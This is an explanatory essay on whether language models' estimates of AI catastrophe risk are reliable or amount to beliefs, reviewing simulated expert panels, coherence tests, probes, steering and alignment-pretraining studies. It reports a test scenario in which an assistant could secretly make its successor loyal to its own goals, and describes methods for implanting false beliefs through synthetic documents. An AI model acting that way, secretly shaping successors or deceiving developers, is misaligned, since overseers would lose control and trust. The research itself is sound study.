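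One test used questions with known answers, drawn from three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. One result was hidden at a time, and the panel estimated it from the others. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points when using the average of the other results as the estimate.

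The panels needed to know which agents they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of agents and benchmarks, the correlation within tasks fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. This is a good sign, because it shows that the estimates respond to relevant information. But it also shows that the task was possible because the models could compare a named agent with others whose results they were given. They can't make a similar comparison for AI catastrophe, because there are no earlier cases.

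The panels' plausible ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Discussion also made the panels' answers look more certain than was justified. In one study, answers from the same model playing five roles differed by an average of 2.4 points before discussion and 0.5 points after it, but answers from different models in the same role still differed by 4.4 points afterward.

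Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies with human experts. In one, two panels estimated the chance that attackers with AI help would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one panel's by 5.0 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two panels differed from each other by 16.6. When experts disagree this much, agreement with one group of them is an easy standard to meet.

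The models did worse on long-term questions. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, both models' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz find the same pattern in all three studies: estimates agree closely near known starting values and differ more further away. A question about human extinction has no deadline and no precedent, so it is very far from any known starting value.

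The models' estimates of ransom payments were too low because most panel members misread the question. It asked how much victims pay when they do pay, but the instructions listed both a 30% chance that victims pay and an average payment of $550,000, and most panel members multiplied the two. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified this, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. A model asked for p(doom) could similarly confuse "the risk if AGI arrives" with "the overall risk", and its answers would then appear incoherent because it had misread a question.

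The ransom question came from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which nine human experts and experts simulated by language models estimated the same quantities. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the models gave much lower estimates of how much AI would increase things such as the number of attackers, and a lower total risk. The gap grew as the AI system in the scenario became more capable. The models were also more certain than the people.

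Small errors like these can multiply into a large one. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying how often an attack starts, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does. They split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts by each. If the estimates of all four quantities were too low by a factor of 1.5, the calculated risk would be too low by a factor of about 5. They designed the method for loss of control as well as cyberattacks but have tested it most extensively on cyberattacks, and they note that data on actual harm from AI are scarce.

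Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that models generally rated cybersecurity risks lower than human experts did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls simulated experts promising but cites problems such as a bias towards well-documented situations and the difficulty of checking estimates without known answers.

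Success on cybersecurity questions gives some reason to trust a model's estimate of p(doom). If a model couldn't estimate an AI agent's success rate from a table of similar agents, we would have little reason to trust its estimate of a much harder quantity. But success mostly shows that the model can use good evidence when it has some, and p(doom) is hard to estimate mainly because such evidence is lacking.

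### Why passing the tests is not enough

A model may give stable answers only because it has memorised them, and coherence tests don't rule this out either. A model that has memorised the figure of 10% will pass the negation check if it can subtract 10 from 100. Memorised figures can even fit together across several questions if they come from the same coherent source. Figures from different sources may clash. For example, a model could take a high probability of AGI from technology executives and a low risk of extinction from sceptical forecasters, and each number might accurately reflect what one of the groups thinks.

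Asking all the questions in one conversation makes the test much easier. A model that has just written "90%" and "20%" can multiply them and give an overall risk of at least 18%. This shows that it can do the arithmetic, but not that it would have given the same answer if asked only the direct question. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Violations of two other rules rose, from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrasing and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule.

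When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent with the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably become more consistent with other rules or more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of their checks. For any single question about AI catastrophe, any answer from 0% to 100% can be part of a coherent set of forecasts.

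Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that widely used ways of estimating a model's confidence can look well calibrated and still break the rules of probability, so researchers need to test both calibration and coherence where they can. A coherent result applies only to the questions tested. *Dutch Books for Language Models* notes that adding events can never reduce the measured incoherence, so a model that passes with three questions may fail when the test grows to ten.

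Asking each question in a separate session prevents a model from adjusting its answers to fit each other, and asking unusual questions makes memorised figures less useful. Many texts give a risk by 2100, but few give one by 2063 or the risk if AGI arrives in a particular decade. If a model's answers to such questions fit together, it is unlikely to have copied them all, although it may have filled the gaps between a few memorised figures.

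## Whether a model's number is a belief

Whether a model's stable, coherent p(doom) counts as a belief depends on what a belief is. Philosophers disagree about that, but experiments can test some of the disputed points.

### Four criteria for a belief

Economists have a standard way to find out what people really think, which is to pay them for accurate forecasts. Suppose someone announces a probability x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If the person's real probability is p, the expected payment is

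1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

The expected payment is highest when the announced probability x equals the believed probability p, so a person earns the most by reporting honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the method fails for language models, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. It would also fail for people if the event were human extinction. Nobody would be alive to spend the payment if the event happened, so the most profitable announcement would be 0%.

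Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, all of which researchers can record. They can then use a probe, a small separate program, to try to read something from the activations, such as whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a pattern in the activations is like a belief. The last column shows how the criteria apply to p(doom).

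| Criterion | What it requires | Test on p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern gives right answers where the model should know them | Check the probe on settled facts about AI and on AI forecasts with known outcomes |
| Coherence | It follows the rules of probability and survives rewording | Read the estimates for extinction, for survival and for several deadlines, and compare them |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Fit the probe on subjects such as weather and life expectancy, then apply it unchanged to AI risk |
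| Use | The model relies on it when it produces text | Alter the pattern and see whether the stated risk and related advice change to match |

A pattern can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. None of the tests requires knowing the true p(doom). Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence within the next decade" from tests of accuracy, because nobody knows whether they are true. They compare the problem to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where an interpreter starts with topics such as whether it is raining and moves on to monetary policy later.

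Accuracy and coherence are not enough to show that a probe measures a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that classified sentences with more than 80% accuracy, but fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe can also track a property that resembles truth, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence. Such a property nearly always coincides with truth on settled facts but may not on p(doom), so a probe that tracks what people who write about AI tend to think could pass tests of accuracy and coherence and still miss the model's own estimate, if it has one.

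### The number as an echo

The sceptical view is that the number only echoes human writing. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and text about AI catastrophe is largely opinion because nobody has observed the event. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of about 10–25% in interviews. It also says that Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. A model that blended such figures could easily arrive near 10%. In Kauk's survey, 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or similar sources.

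But most human beliefs also come from other people. Someone who accepts that smoking causes cancer because doctors say so still believes it. Herrmann and Levinstein also reject the argument that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. They say this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce.

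This reply works better for geography than for p(doom). Most authors know where Paris is, so a model that represents its location can better predict text about it. No author knows the true risk of an AI catastrophe, so a model needs to represent what authors think in order to predict what they write, and an estimate of the true risk would hardly help. Training on forecasts with known outcomes could still give a model some general forecasting skill, which it might apply to AI.

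### Changing what models read about AI

If models echo their training text, changing the text should change their answers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect behaviour. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. The first version's training data was ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI by discarding about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they added millions of synthetic documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

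They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The scenarios fell into two groups, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in only one of them.

| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
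|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The effect partly survived post-training. With a system prompt requesting good behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly in 9% of the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one, so the influence of training text on the finished model is hard to predict. That influence may also fade. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence from similar experiments, including one in which the effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, a step that Tice and colleagues did not include.

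Their main results contain no estimates of AI risk. Choosing an action is different from making a forecast, and a model could behave well while predicting that other AI systems will not. But they have released the models, so other researchers could put the 2023 survey question to all four and record the token probabilities. Kauk proposed withholding published estimates from training as a test, and the version trained without most AI text comes close to this. If it gave much the same answer as the ordinary version, that would weaken the case that models echo published estimates. A different answer would be harder to interpret, because the removed text included nearly everything about AI, not only the estimates. The models are also small and may not give sensible answers to such a question.

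### The number as a character's answer

On another view, the number belongs to a character the model is writing. Post-training teaches a model to write as a helpful assistant, but the same model can write as a pirate or a sceptical economist. On this view, "I think the risk is 10%" is the assistant's line, and we can learn no more about the model from it than we can learn about a playwright from a line in a play. Tice and colleagues similarly describe their scenarios as measuring how the model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave.

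The character may also have its own opinions about AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that models learn what an AI assistant is like from their training text, and that writing about superintelligent AI dwells on how it could go wrong. It cites Anthropic research in which one of the most prominent concepts active inside a model asked about itself was AI becoming self-aware, escaping human control and threatening humanity. A high p(doom) could therefore come from a stock character in fiction and commentary rather than from an assessment of the risk.

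Someone who thinks the number is a belief can reply that the assistant is the character almost every user talks to. If its estimate stays the same across conversations and shapes its advice, it matters little in practice whether the belief is the character's or the model's. The character also gets all its information from the model.

Researchers could test how much the assistant role affects the number by asking the model to play several roles with no known opinion on AI, such as a hospital administrator or a structural engineer. If it answered about 10% in every role, the number would probably not depend on the assistant character. Telling the model to play a famous AI sceptic would be a poor test, because a model that played the part well would change its answer whatever it believed. The superforecaster persona has the same weakness.

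### Belief as a stable disposition

On a third view, a belief is a stable tendency to answer and act in certain ways, and requires nothing further inside the model. People attributed beliefs to each other successfully long before anyone could examine a brain, and decision theorists infer a person's beliefs from their choices. On this view, a model believes the probability is about 10% if it gives roughly that figure under many wordings, defends it against bad arguments and takes it into account in its work.

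Slocum, Minder and colleagues developed tests for this in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and measured how deeply the model came to hold them. The most successful method was to train the model further on 40,000 synthetic news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed the claim was true, mixed with the same amount of ordinary web text. They compared this with persuasive system prompts and direct edits to the model's stored associations.

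The tests went well beyond asking for the baking temperature:

- The model wrote code for a smart oven, which showed whether it used the false temperature in practical work.
- It estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends indirectly on how hot the ovens run.
- A warning said that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles.
- A second model argued against the claim over four turns.

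After training on synthetic documents, the model mostly kept to all but the most absurd false claims in all of these situations. System prompts worked well until someone challenged the claim, and direct edits worked poorly throughout. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that even after special training to accept claims in the prompt, models gave up those claims more easily under pressure than they gave up claims implanted through documents. This is a reason to distrust a p(doom) that a model gives only after reading an essay on AI risk in the same conversation.

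Slocum and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, but this did almost nothing to weaken the implanted claims. The model rarely changed an answer it had reached early in its reasoning. Kauk's finding that more reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates is consistent with a similar tendency, but it doesn't show that the estimates are beliefs.

The disposition view is hard to apply when behaviour is inconsistent. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There may be no good answer to whether the model believed the law. The result can also depend on how belief is measured. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on three pairs of beliefs,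 then gave them psychological questionnaires to see whether scores changed most on the one that matched the belief. When the researchers measured the probability of each rating, this happened for none of the three pairs in one model and for one pair in the other. With a different measure, which they added afterwards, it happened for two of the three pairs in both models.

*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to the subject of AI risk. Its training documents described users of AI assistants as well-meaning or ill-meaning. The documents changed what models said about users and how much they agreed that the world in general is good and safe. Text about one subject can therefore shift a model's outlook on a much broader one. But the questionnaire recorded six levels of agreement, not probabilities, and neither this study nor the work of Slocum and colleagues reports a numerical estimate of AI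 risk among its main results.

To test whether published figures influence a model's p(doom), researchers could train one copy of an open model on documents about an invented 2026 survey with a median p(doom) of 2%, and another copy on the same documents with a median of 40%. Slocum and colleagues found it especially easy to implant beliefs about events after a model's training cutoff, so both copies would probably believe the survey was real. If the copies then gave very different estimates of their own, that would show that published figures strongly influence the model's p(doom). If they also divided a budget for preventing disasters differently, the survey figure would be affecting their decisions as well as their answers. A third copy, trained on documents about an unrelated survey, would show how much the extra training alone changes the results.

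### An internal estimate that words may not report

A model might also hold an estimate that it doesn't state. Post-training shapes what a model says, so a developer could train it to say 5% without changing whatever it uses internally when it plans or gives advice. The best argument for examining a model's internals is that researchers have already found useful information there. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which probes could read the state of the board from the activations of a model trained to play the board game Othello.

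The sceptic replies that a model may have no belief about AI risk to find, since it doesn't need to store an estimate and may produce one only when a user asks. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this possibility for beliefs in general. They think it would not be very helpful to describe language models as having beliefs if no internal pattern meets their criteria for belief.

Probes for truth have only partly worked. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. It classified most of them as true and the corresponding real facts as false. They then built a stricter probe for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, into which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true claims. This probe distinguished most of the false claims from true ones but failed on the most plausible false ones.

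Even where the stricter probe succeeded, the model may have believed the false claims. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of that style. Conversely, a claim that a probe classifies as true may only resemble widely accepted claims. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the pattern for truth differs between positive and negative statements about cities, which counts against uniformity.

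P(doom) adds a further problem, because these probes sort statements into true and false. If such a probe gives "AI will cause human extinction" a 10% chance of being in the "true" group, the 10% describes uncertainty about the model, not the model's estimate of the risk. To measure that estimate, researchers would need a probe that reads degrees of probability, trained on events with known chances, such as dice rolls and deaths at a given age. The probe would also have to work on subjects outside its training data before its result for AI meant much.

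### Why steering an answer does not locate a belief

Instead of only reading activations, researchers can change them. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this with Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions by Perez and colleagues. One set tests whether a model agrees that AI is not an existential threat to humanity. Each question comes with an answer that matches the opinion or behaviour in question (y⁺) and one that doesn't (y⁻). Braun recorded the activations a for both and calculated the average difference over N questions:

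s = (1/N) Σ [a(x_i, y_i⁺) − a(x_i, y_i⁻)]

where x_i is the question. Adding this steering vector s to the activations while the model answers new questions should make the matching answer more likely.

The vector often made the matching answer more likely. On the six sets that responded best, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, depending on how Braun had built the vector. An increase of that size would raise a 10% chance of saying "yes" to between 48% and 72%. But across all sets, about a third of the answers moved in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% by set.

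A vector may change a model's answers about AI risk without acting on the model's belief about AI risk. Braun built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The values ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet all seven kinds worked about equally well. If nearly unrelated directions produce the same change, the success of one doesn't show that the model's belief lies along it.

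A vector could also change something other than the belief, such as how agreeable or cautious the model is, or how inclined it is to write "yes". Questions in the format Perez and colleagues use can ask whether a statement is "something you would say", which is close to asking about a character. They also don't ask for a probability, and models with very different estimates of the risk could all answer "no".

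Steering would be better evidence that the number is a belief if it changed related answers consistently. Suppose a vector built from questions about dice and weather made the model treat any event as more likely. Adding it while the model processes a description of AI catastrophe should raise the stated risk, lower the stated chance of avoiding catastrophe by the same amount, and change advice that depends on the risk. Unrelated answers should stay the same. A vector that only made the model output larger numbers would fail this test, because it would also raise the stated chance of avoiding catastrophe.

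### What self-knowledge could add

Unlike other forecasters, language models are examples of the technology being forecast. If they had some insight into their own abilities, their estimates might contain unpublished information.

Kauk summarises the evidence that language models have insight into themselves. Models can to some degree predict which questions they will answer correctly. Betley and colleagues found that models can describe tendencies they acquired in training. Binder and colleagues found that a model can predict its own behaviour in simple tasks better than other models can predict it. Lindsey found that models sometimes detect changes to their internal states, but unreliably and depending on the context.

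All of this concerns the current model, whereas p(doom) depends mostly on systems that don't exist yet and on what people do with them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives an 80% chance that AI becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a 25% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that the damage is permanent. The overall risk is 10%. If the model had perfect information about its own abilities and raised the 80% to 90%, the overall risk would rise to only 11.25%. If it had evidence that it tended to deceive its developers, it might have more reason to raise the 25%, but it would still be generalising from itself to systems that other companies will train later.

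More expensive models gave higher estimates in Kauk's survey, but his other results offer little support for the idea that models based their estimates on their own capability. At a given price, newer models are usually more capable, so they should also have given higher estimates if that were the explanation. His regression found no clear link between release date and the estimate, although a modest increase remains possible.

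Price also had a larger effect on the upper end of the models' 90% intervals than on their best estimates. When the price was ten times as high, the odds were 1.49 times as high for the upper bound, 1.29 for the best estimate and 1.13 for the lower bound. Self-knowledge could explain this pattern, but so could broader knowledge of the arguments for high risk. A model's own weakness is also not a good reason for it to give a low answer, since the question is about future AI rather than the model answering it.

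A better test would change a model's abilities while leaving its information about AI alone. Researchers could train an open model to be much better at computer hacking, using only technical exercises, and ask it before and after for its p(doom) and how well it can hack. If the trained version accurately reported its new skill but gave the same p(doom), it would have information about its own abilities that didn't affect its estimate. If its p(doom) rose, the researchers would still have to check whether the exercises had only made it write more about danger. They could do this by asking both versions about an unrelated risk, such as asteroids.
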